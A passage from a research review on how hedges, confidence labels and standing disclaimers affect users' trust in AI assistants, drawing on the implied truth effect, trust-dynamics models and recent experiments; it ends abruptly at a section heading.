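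Participants had good reason to believe unmarked headlines more. In the first experiment, half of all headlines were false, but only a third of the untagged ones were (6 of 18). In the second, when there were no "TRUE" stamps, only a fifth of the unstamped headlines were false (4 of 20). These results therefore don't show that people read too much into a missing warning, and in the first experiment their ratings of untagged headlines rose by only about a hundredth of the scale. The harm was that participants believed the false unmarked headlines more, along with the true ones.

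Pennycook and colleagues warn that tags could increase belief in false news overall if they reach fewer than a third of false headlines. The break-even point is about 32% based on the percentages for false headlines in the second experiment, and about 21% based on the ratings in the first. But these calculations assume that the implied truth effect stays the same size when fewer headlines have tags. According to the researchers' model, it should shrink if readers realise that most headlines go unchecked.

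### Attempts to find the effect again

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment, run in May 2017, shortly before the first of Pennycook's. Participants saw six false headlines and three true ones, and in some groups four of the false ones carried a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag. Belief in the untagged false headlines rose by an estimated 0.02 and 0.04 on a four-point scale, close to the 0.03 that Pennycook's team found, but the margin of error was too wide to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the effect, although it is often cited as a failure to find one.

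More recent experiments have tested labels on AI-generated images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts and asked whether the events pictured had really happened. Six pictures were AI-generated or altered with AI, and in two of the three groups, three of these carried a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered a picture's perceived authenticity by about 0.09, while seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures by 0.019. The increase was clear for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI pictures (0.011). If that difference is real, the labels mostly increased trust in real photographs, but the study was too small to establish this.

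*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from a much larger sample of 11,044 people across two experiments. Labelling only some of the AI-generated content made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 participants to judge the claims in 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones. Exactly half of the claims in each set were true, so neither the presence nor the absence of an "AI-Generated" label indicated whether a claim was true. Yet people who saw labels were more likely than people who saw none to believe false claims beside human-made pictures. They were also less likely to believe true claims beside AI-generated pictures, and they became slightly worse at telling true claims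 from false ones (d′ fell from 0.47 to 0.41).

The instructions may have contributed by describing the task as identifying false claims, which could have led people to treat any label as a clue. Still, the result suggests that people may not only misjudge the hit rate but also take the absence of a warning about one risk as reassurance about another. For example, if a coding agent asks for approval before it deletes files, users may take its silence while it writes a function as a sign that the function has no bugs.

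Warnings can also counteract the implied truth effect by making people more suspicious in general. *It Works When It Works* found that labelling some AI-generated political images had almost no overall effect on whether people thought later, unlabelled AI images were human-made. According to the paper's analysis, this was because the labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

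Warnings can raise a user's estimate of how often an assistant is wrong, which can offset the reassurance of seeing an answer without one. Suppose someone believes that an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, then sees several hedges and raises the estimate to 20%. If this person assumes that the assistant hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, Bayes' theorem puts the chance of an error in an unhedged answer at 5.3%. The user trusts unhedged answers about as much as before, so little overall change in trust doesn't mean that people ignore missing warnings.

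### Unhedged answers beside hedged ones

No published experiment appears to have compared how much users believe the same unhedged wrong answers when an assistant hedges some of its other answers and when the same assistant never hedges. The findings about headlines therefore have not been tested in the most important case for conversations with an assistant, though a few studies come close.

The study closest to this question is *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). Its 210 participants looked at recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI partner picks one and places it. Most participants couldn't see which piece the AI had picked and had to judge from its message whether to accept the move. With the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell correct placements from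 wrong ones.

The researchers then gave one group messages with a precise description of the chosen piece, and another group the same messages with a hedge added to wrong placements. The hedges cut acceptance of wrong placements from 59% to about 35%. If people had taken the missing hedges as a sign of safety, acceptance of the unhedged right placements should have risen. Instead it fell from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance.

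This is some evidence against a strong implied truth effect, but it has limits. People judged recorded moves, had nothing to lose, and already accepted right placements at a high rate. The comparison also concerns unhedged moves that were right, whereas the danger is that people will trust unhedged moves that are wrong. In another group, the researchers placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which separated right from wrong placements about as poorly (AUROC about 0.55) as the hedges Sadi's team studied. Poelitz and colleagues report that people deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and that such hedges can do more harm than good. That overall result doesn't show how much of the harm, if any, came from trusting the unhedged moves.

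Hedges can also apply to parts of an answer. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions using AI-written answers and, if they wished, the source documents. When the interface highlighted suspect sentences, the share of correct quiz answers rose from 78% to 84–88%, depending on the highlighting style.

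But in this study, unmarked sentences were unusually safe to trust. The published counts show that the detector flagged all 104 sentences that contradicted or went beyond the sources, along with 19 of the 501 that the sources supported. Readers who skipped every unmarked sentence would have missed none of the planted errors. In a small follow-up with deliberately wrong labels, people scored lower, but the comparison can't show how much of the harm came from false marks and how much from trusting unmarked text.

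Papers on similar tools have raised this concern without testing it. A participant in a trial of *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, said people might assume the rest of the text was fine. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a way to score uncertainty in each part of an AI answer, makes the same point and adds that the problem is worst for false claims that the AI repeats every time. The unmarked text would then include the errors that sound most certain.

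### Whether the effect should carry over

The main reason to expect the effect in conversations is that users may suppose an assistant assesses its confidence in every answer, since it writes them all, whereas people reading the news know that fact-checkers can't read everything. If users suppose this, c in Pennycook's model is 1, and a missing hedge is as reassuring as it can be. Delay can't explain a missing hedge either. A headline may lack a tag because it is new (a leaked email from 2017 indicated that Facebook took more than three days to add one), but a hedge comes with the answer or not at all.

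Ordinary conversation encourages the same inference. When a colleague who often says "I think" states something flatly, listeners reasonably conclude that the colleague is surer of it. Users who applied this reasoning to the models in Sadi's study would be badly misled.

However, a hedge is much less noticeable than a red stamp. The implied truth effect was small when the warning was a discreet tag and larger when it was a stamp that the researchers had explained, so a "might" in the middle of a paragraph could have little effect on how people read the next answer. Users may also see hedges as politeness or legal caution, in which case a missing hedge would mean little to them.

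A hedge also comes from the same assistant that wrote the unhedged answers, so it may lower trust in all of them, as in the calculation where the user's estimate of the base rate rose from 5% to 20%. A tag on one publisher's story, by contrast, gives little reason to doubt another publisher. This difference seems the strongest reason to doubt that the headline results will carry over unchanged to AI assistants.

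Users also don't need to see any hedges before they trust an unhedged answer. People in the puzzle study accepted 78% of wrong placements when the AI's messages were in their original form. The implied truth effect is only the extra trust created by warnings on other answers, so it has little room to grow where people already accept most errors. An experiment could therefore find no implied truth effect even among users who rely far too much on the absence of a warning.

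## How trust changes with repeated experience

Most people in the puzzle study accepted wrong moves from an AI partner they had never worked with. With more experience they might have become more careful, as people do with a colleague who keeps making mistakes. Whether users of an AI assistant become more careful depends largely on whether they find out which of its answers were wrong.

### A model of trust over time

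Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally of good and bad experiences. If a is the tally of good ones and b the tally of bad ones, then

Expected trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Trust runs from 0 to 1. Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b, which may be larger. The starting values stand for the attitude a person brings to the system. (Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as the tallies grow, and the formula gives its mean.)

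Suppose a user starts with a = b = 2, and a failure counts three times as much as a success.

| | a | b | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After 1 failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| After 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

The failure undoes more than a third of the trust that ten successes built, and the user needs 18 more successes to regain it. If the failure had come after 100 successes, trust would have dropped only from 0.98 to 0.95, but the user would have needed 153 more successes to get back to 0.98. After a longer record of success, a failure therefore reduces trust less, but full recovery takes longer.

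Trust eventually settles. If the system succeeds a share r of the time, and successes and failures have weights s and f, the long-run level is

rs ÷ [rs + (1 − r)f]

With the weights in the example, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. If we read a trust rating as a probability, a user with these weights will underestimate the system however long they use it. Trust matches reliability in the long run only when the two weights are equal.

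The model also implies that the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust. After ten successes and one failure, trust is 0.71 whether the failure came first or last. This is convenient but probably too simple, since it doesn't account for first impressions or for a recent shock whose effect fades.

### How well the model fits real people

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered simulated drones while a detector searched the drones' images for threats. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Some of this accuracy came from using people's own ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. When the model got a new rating only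 every 25 trials, the typical error rose to 0.085.

Most people's trust changed smoothly and then levelled off, as the model predicts. Guo and Yang call these people Bayesian decision makers. A few "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout, and the "oscillators'" trust swung widely.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three groups among 130 people who worked with a worse detector, right 62% to 70% of the time. These are the averages for each group:

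| | Bayesian (91 people) | Disbelievers (25) | Oscillators (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a and b | 232 and 128 | 72 and 335 | 3.8 and 3.5 |
| Weight of a success | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Weight of a failure | 1.88 | 6.48 | 0.07 |
| Typical prediction error | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Trials on which they checked the detector | 51% | 78% | 54% |

In the largest group, a failure counted no more than a success, and the starting values are so high that a single failure would lower trust by only about a third of a percentage point. A few people with extreme values may have distorted these averages, but the averages suggest that many users' trust is much less fragile than in the worked example. For disbelievers, a failure counted about 15 times as much as a success. The model barely describes the oscillators, because their weights are near zero and so predict almost constant trust.

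Despite checking so much, disbelievers did not detect clearly more threats, and they did worse at their other task, keeping a drifting circle on target. Their average total score was 963 out of 1,500, compared with 1,082 for the Bayesian group. They had also expected less of automation before they started. Chung and Yang used this and other traits to predict which group a person would belong to, with 70% accuracy. Assigning everyone to the Bayesian group would have been just as accurate, because 70% of participants belonged to it, but the prediction did correctly identify some of the others.

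A bigger weakness for warnings is that the model represents only one kind of trust. Chung and Yang's detector announced either "Danger" or "Clear". In the least reliable condition, only 18% of "Danger" alarms were correct, compared with 96% of "Clear" signals. A sensible user would have trusted "Clear" much more than "Danger", but participants gave a single trust rating, and the model counts a correct "Clear" and a correct "Danger" as the same kind of success.

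### Losing trust and winning it back

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on how people lose trust in an AI's answers. Participants played a betting game with 60 questions, each shown with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions were about made-up events, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

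One group saw only answers with informative confidence figures. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more with informative figures. The first group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly, compared with 5 cents and 78% for the second group.

Bets recovered slowly after confidently wrong answers. In a follow-up that varied the number of these answers, people who had seen five were still betting 5.3 cents after question 40, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. By then, the first group judged the answers almost as well as the second (90% correct compared with 92%), so they had relearned how to use the confidence figures but had not regained faith in their own judgements. Their smaller bets cost them money, because anyone who is right more than half the time earns most by betting the maximum.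 A single confidently wrong answer had no clear effect on bets.

Since people bet on their own judgement of each answer, their bets mostly reflect how much they trusted the confidence figure. A confidently wrong answer is like a missed warning, and a right answer given with low confidence is like a false warning. Seeing five right answers with low confidence reduced people's bets less than seeing five confidently wrong ones. But the two groups later earned similar amounts, 4.2 and 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for people who had seen neither.

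Distrust also spread from one type of question to another. When the AI was confidently wrong only about maths, or only about trivia, bets on that type of question fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other type fell by 0.53 cents. So users who catch an assistant making an error it gave no warning about, such as a wrong drug dose, may also become warier of its answers about history, whether or not those are less reliable.

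Trust can also recover without any new evidence of reliability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot delivered building materials. Trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot succeeded and fell to 57.0 after it failed. The robot then apologized with a sad face, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the drop. The apology contained no information about whether the robot would fail again, so it is hard to call this recovery an improvement in calibration.

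### Learning without feedback

Guo and Yang assume that people learn at once whether the system succeeded, but users of AI assistants often don't. They tend to ask about things they don't know, and when they ask for advice about diets or careers, the outcomes may take years to appear and have many other causes.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an adviser's past accuracy affects whether people accept its answer. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or never right. In the fifth, it always disagreed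 with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Question in the last conversation | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
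| 3 (420 students) | One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (AI adviser only) | One the participant was confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people followed the adviser with a good record much more often than the one with a bad record. Without it, the record made no clear difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because it assigned people at random to get feedback or not. (Half of its participants saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and the figures in the table leave them out. They followed the hints less often, but again the record mattered only with feedback.)

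In Experiment 3, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, so 67% of these participants gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. The adviser had been reliable until then, and feedback had taught them so, which probably made them more likely to accept its first mistake. They had learned how far to trust the adviser in general, but had no way to tell that this answer was an exception. A warning on an occasional bad answer is therefore more useful when the adviser has a good record.

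Feedback didn't always stop people from following a bad adviser either. In Experiment 1, 61% followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, though they had been unsure of their initial answer.

Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. At the first disagreement, before either adviser had a track record, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the human 50% of the time. Among people whose AI adviser was always right, the rate reached 90% by the last conversation, a rise that could be due to chance. Among those whose AI adviser was right half the time, it fell to 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. However, another comparison, which took better account of whether the advice was true, found that a good record did increase trust somewhat, from 74% to 90%. In the tally model, users who start with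 high trust would have a far above b at the outset, not a = b = 2.

People outside the laboratory could do better. The participants earned nothing for correct answers and had all five conversations in one sitting. The researchers also made sure that participants' initial answers were wrong on half of the questions they discussed, so participants could not judge the adviser by how often it agreed with them. As Jones's team notes, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people could partly judge an adviser without feedback when it guessed the dates of historical events, perhaps because some guesses were absurd. Someone who knows a little about a subject may notice an assistant's mistakes in the same way.

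Other evidence suggests that feedback helps people learn to use AI advice. People in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) got advice from an AI without finding out whether it was right, and on the whole they showed no sign of learning over time. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), where feedback was immediate, people got better at using an AI's confidence scores, even misleading ones. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) compared many earlier experiments and found that explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI mainly when people also learned the outcomes. The experiments with and without feedback differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain that result.

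None of Jones's experiments included warnings on particular answers, but a warning is also advice that an answer may be wrong. Users who never learn whether the flagged answers were wrong cannot tell well-placed warnings from random ones. If people treat warnings as Jones's participants treated advice, they will keep responding to them much as they did at first, even if the warnings become much better or worse placed. Even people who learn how often warnings are true may respond poorly, as the probability matching in the alarm experiments showed.

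### When beliefs or behaviour don't move

Even when people get immediate feedback on an AI's answers, they may not change how reliable they say it is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which 240 people used a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. On each of 30 trials, people chose whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was right, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

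People didn't change their estimates after 67.3% of the trials. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes with those of an ideal learner, who updates as in the tally model with successes and failures weighted equally. On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as the ideal learner's (a slope of 0.494). When only the trials where the estimate moved are counted, the slope was 0.949, close to the ideal. The overall average therefore combines many estimates that didn't move with fewer that moved by about the right amount. The second slope may overstate how well people update, because it leaves out every trial where they should have changed their estimate but didn't.

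Some of this stability is reasonable. Suppose someone estimates the AI's accuracy at 70%, based on what feels like ten past cases. One more success should raise the estimate to 73%, and one failure should lower it to 64%. A person who rounds to the nearest ten would still say 70% after the success. As Biswas's team stresses, an unchanged estimate therefore doesn't prove that the person's belief stayed the same.

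People whose estimates never changed in 30 trials started about 30 points from the AI's real accuracy and ended there, so rounding by people who were already right can't explain all the unchanged estimates. The others started equally far off but ended 21 points away. Both groups saw equally surprising feedback, and people's self-confidence and knowledge of AI did little to predict whose estimates would stay the same throughout a task.

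Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways in which learning can fail. People's stated belief may not change, may change too little, or may change while their behaviour stays the same. They didn't test the third directly, but Jones's experiments offer some evidence for it. In Experiment 1, people rated the never-right adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most had just followed it. In Experiment 2, without feedback, people judged that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the never-right one (3.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale) but followed both equally. People gave these ratings after the last conversation, so some may have formed their opinions too late to act on them.

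People can also adjust their behaviour too little when they know the error rate. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, followed by a summary of the results. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Between the lowest and highest failure rates, the value of the chance fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about their skill at this may have reduced the differences between bids.

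### Errors that people notice and errors they don't

Anthis's team expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, since a tool that fails at easy tasks seems less predictable. The difference in bids was about a cent and could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest it was small because both patterns were equally easy to see. Every failure in the demonstration was visible, which is rarely true of an assistant's mistakes.

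*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined errors that people had to find for themselves. Participants read an AI's reasoning, some of which contained a planted flaw. Those who spotted the flaw reported much lower trust than those who missed it, whose trust stayed close to the level for sound reasoning. Omissions were the hardest to find. People missed the flaw and reported high trust or agreement in 27.5% of the cases where the AI had left something out, compared with 14.5% of the cases where it had contradicted itself. People who spot flaws may be more sceptical to begin with, so spotting the flaw may not explain all of the difference in trust. A missing warning is also an omission, and is likely to be at least as easy to overlook as one in the AI's reasoning.

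A visible error can reduce trust even when it does no harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a university timetable with an adviser who sometimes failed to notice an invalid course. The adviser or an AI assistant always corrected the mistake, so every participant ended up with a valid timetable. People who saw a mistake still trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, and they did not trust the AI more for catching it. If people react the same way to an assistant that flags its own errors, they could trust it less than one that makes the same errors without flagging them.

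When an assistant gives warnings, users' checking habits determine which errors they see. The assistant in the earlier example is wrong 5% of the time and flags 80% of its errors. Out of 1,000 answers, a careful user checks the 135 with a warning but none of the other 865, 10 of which are wrong.

This user gets full feedback on the warnings but almost none on the unflagged answers. If trust in the warnings follows the tally model, with a = b = 2 at the start and false warnings counting three times as much as true ones, it will fall to 0.13, although 30% of the warnings are true. Trust in unflagged answers will stay roughly where it began if people learn nothing from answers they don't check, as Jones's results suggest, or rise if they count every answer that causes no trouble as a success. Either way, it depends little on how many errors the assistant fails to flag. If the assistant flagged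 only half of its wrong answers, 25 errors would go unflagged instead of 10, and a user who checked only flagged answers would see fewer true warnings but no sign of the 15 additional unflagged errors.

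## Confidence statements and standing disclaimers in AI assistants

An AI assistant can vary its warnings from answer to answer, by hedging or by showing a label such as "low confidence", or it can put the same notice under everything it writes. Varying warnings can help users decide which answers to check, if the assistant shows less confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. A constant notice may still make people more careful, but it doesn't distinguish between answers.

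### How people respond to stated confidence

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched the accuracy of the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on five it was medium.

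The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched whether the advice was right, but by only 2 points when it didn't. A low-confidence label on right advice, in effect a false warning, made people less likely to follow it. Fregosi and colleagues found that when the AI's stated confidence was high, people who had started with a wrong answer were about twice as likely to switch to the right advice as to stay wrong. When it was not high, they were about six times as likely to stay wrong as to switch.

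Wrong advice given with high confidence, in effect a missed warning, also misled people. Among people who started with the right answer, the ratio of those who abandoned it to those who kept it was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 with low confidence.

Every participant saw both kinds of label from the same AI, so the experiment doesn't compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. People followed the labels even though they were a poor guide. Someone who accepted all the high-confidence advice and rejected all the low-confidence advice would have made the right choice on 8 of those 15 puzzles, barely better than chance.

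Fregosi's team suggests that participants sensed the mismatches, because they rated advice as slightly more useful when the label fitted (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants also rated high-confidence advice as much more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 compared with 1.87), so the 0.12-point difference could arise if slightly more of the fitting labels were high-confidence. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference in accuracy may be due to the puzzles.

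### Why users miss miscalibration

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, compared AIs that expressed different levels of confidence. Participants judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photos, answered questions about the AI, and then judged 30 more photos without feedback.

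In the first experiment, 126 people practised without learning which answers were right. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right.

In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. This time 76% of those with the underconfident AI and 74% of those with the overconfident AI described it correctly. The table shows how both sets of participants then did on the 30 photos. Misuse means following wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting right advice.

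| | Underconfident AI | Well-calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of advice, not told | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Adoption of advice, told | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Misuse rate, not told | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Misuse rate, told | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Disuse rate, not told | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Disuse rate, told | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice, not told | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
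| Gain in accuracy from advice, told | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Telling people that the AI was overconfident reduced misuse but increased disuse, and their accuracy didn't clearly improve. They took its advice less often than people took equally good advice from the well-calibrated AI, although they could have subtracted ten points from each confidence score instead. Their trust in the accuracy of its answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4, even though the answers were as accurate as before.

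People with the underconfident AI barely followed it more, even after learning that it was more accurate than it sounded, and they too came to trust its answers less. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill. The explanation participants read may also have exaggerated the problem. Its example of an overconfident AI claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as that of the overconfident AI in the study.

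Miscalibration of this size is hard to spot even with feedback. An AI that is right 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting seven or fewer answers right out of ten, so seven right answers are weak evidence that its 80% confidence is too high. Most participants in the second experiment probably recognised the problem because the researchers had told them about it.

An overconfident AI's confidence scores can still be useful. In *Learning to Trust*, one AI's scores were all higher than the standard AI's but separated right decisions from wrong ones just as well (d′ was the same). A user could do equally well with either by accepting the standard AI's decisions above 50% confidence and the overconfident AI's only above 75%. People there got better at using such scores with feedback, whereas Li's participants had only ten practice photos. A general statement that an AI is overconfident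 may be a poor substitute for that experience, since it doesn't specify the new threshold.

### "I'm not sure, but"

AI assistants usually express doubt in words rather than percentages. In a 2023 experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw AI answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong, and all participants could follow links or search the web. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges did little or nothing to distinguish wrong answers from right ones (d′ of about zero).

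| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, without a hedge | – | 67.0% | 56.4% | 67.2% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, with a hedge | – | – | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Right AI answers accepted, without a hedge | – | 88.5% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
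| Right AI answers accepted, with a hedge | – | – | 89.2% | 83.1% |
| Intention to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. The changes with impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") were smaller and could have been due to chance. But agreement and accuracy did not clearly differ between the two wordings, so the experiment is only limited evidence that the first-person wording works better. The clearest difference was that people who saw the first-person version were less willing to use the AI again.

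Impersonal and first-person hedges may work differently. Impersonal hedges reduced agreement mainly on the answers that carried them, from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. With first-person hedges, the gap was smaller (79.5% and 73.4%), and people seemed to be more careful throughout. People's explanations for the AI's doubt fit this pattern. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

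Kim and colleagues didn't test for the implied truth effect, but their results allow a rough check. If hedges on some answers made the others seem safer, people should have accepted more of the unhedged wrong answers. They accepted 67.0% of these when the AI never hedged, 67.2% when it sometimes hedged impersonally and 56.4% when it sometimes hedged in the first person. These estimates show no sign of the effect, though they come from separate statistical models, so small differences between them mean little.

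Randomly placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, even though they couldn't show which answers were wrong. This is probably because the hedges prompted people to check the answers, which helped them spot the wrong ones. With first-person hedges, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

This benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people responded to first-person hedges the same way when only 5% of answers were wrong, then for every 1,000 hedged answers they would accept about 4 fewer wrong ones and reject nearly 30 more right ones. Kim's AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra caution worthwhile. Even so, people with no AI were at least as accurate as those who saw hedges, and they finished sooner than people whose AI never hedged.

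### Labels, percentages and sources

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested different ways of presenting doubt in a much larger experiment. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong and came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with matching wording, or nothing. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

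People were poor at judging whether the answers were right. One wrong answer gave a starting dose for a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high, and another recommended watering a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. They rated answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal at 3.62, so the signal affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

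Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, but often no format differed clearly from showing nothing. These differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

The result suggests that a better warning format would do little to protect a chatbot's reputation, because people judge it mainly by whether it was right. Confidence signals may still be useful, since they are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right, and in everyday use people often never find out.

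Errors made with high confidence reduce trust the most, although this may be partly because trust was higher to begin with. Warren and colleagues suggest that it may be safer for a chatbot to understate its confidence. This would reduce confident errors, but it would also put more low-confidence labels on right answers. Fregosi's participants usually did not follow good advice with that label.

Warren's team also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from a source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer and that there was no need to check it again, so even a perfectly calibrated figure of 85% would mislead that user.

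The experiment measured opinions, not behaviour, and participants had no decision to make. That probably made the signals easier to ignore, so their effects could be larger in real use.

### What a constant notice can tell a user

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" appears on every answer, so its hit rate and false-warning rate are both 100%. A warning multiplies the odds of an error by the first rate divided by the second, which in this case is 1. The formula for PPV gives the same result:

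PPV = b × 1 ÷ [b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1] = b

If 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong and every answer carries the same notice, an answer with the notice has a 5% chance of being wrong. The notice's d′ is therefore effectively zero. The formula for d′ breaks down at exactly 100%, because z(1) is infinite, but its two terms cancel if the notice appears on 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones, or on any other equal share. Users also have no unmarked answers to compare with the marked ones.

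A constant notice can change a user's estimate of how often answers are wrong. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong but a user thinks only 1% are, and that a check takes a minute and always finds the error. This user will check an answer only if an error would waste more than 100 minutes, although the right threshold is 20 minutes. If a notice corrects the user's estimate, the user will start to check answers where an error would waste an hour and will still skip trivial ones.

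A notice with a d′ of zero can improve decisions, but only because the user adds information that isn't in the notice, such as how serious an error would be. The notice also needs to change the user's estimate of the error rate by about the right amount. "AI can make mistakes" gives no error rate, and a user who took it to mean that 40% of answers are wrong would check whenever an error would waste more than two and a half minutes.

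### When stronger notices lower trust

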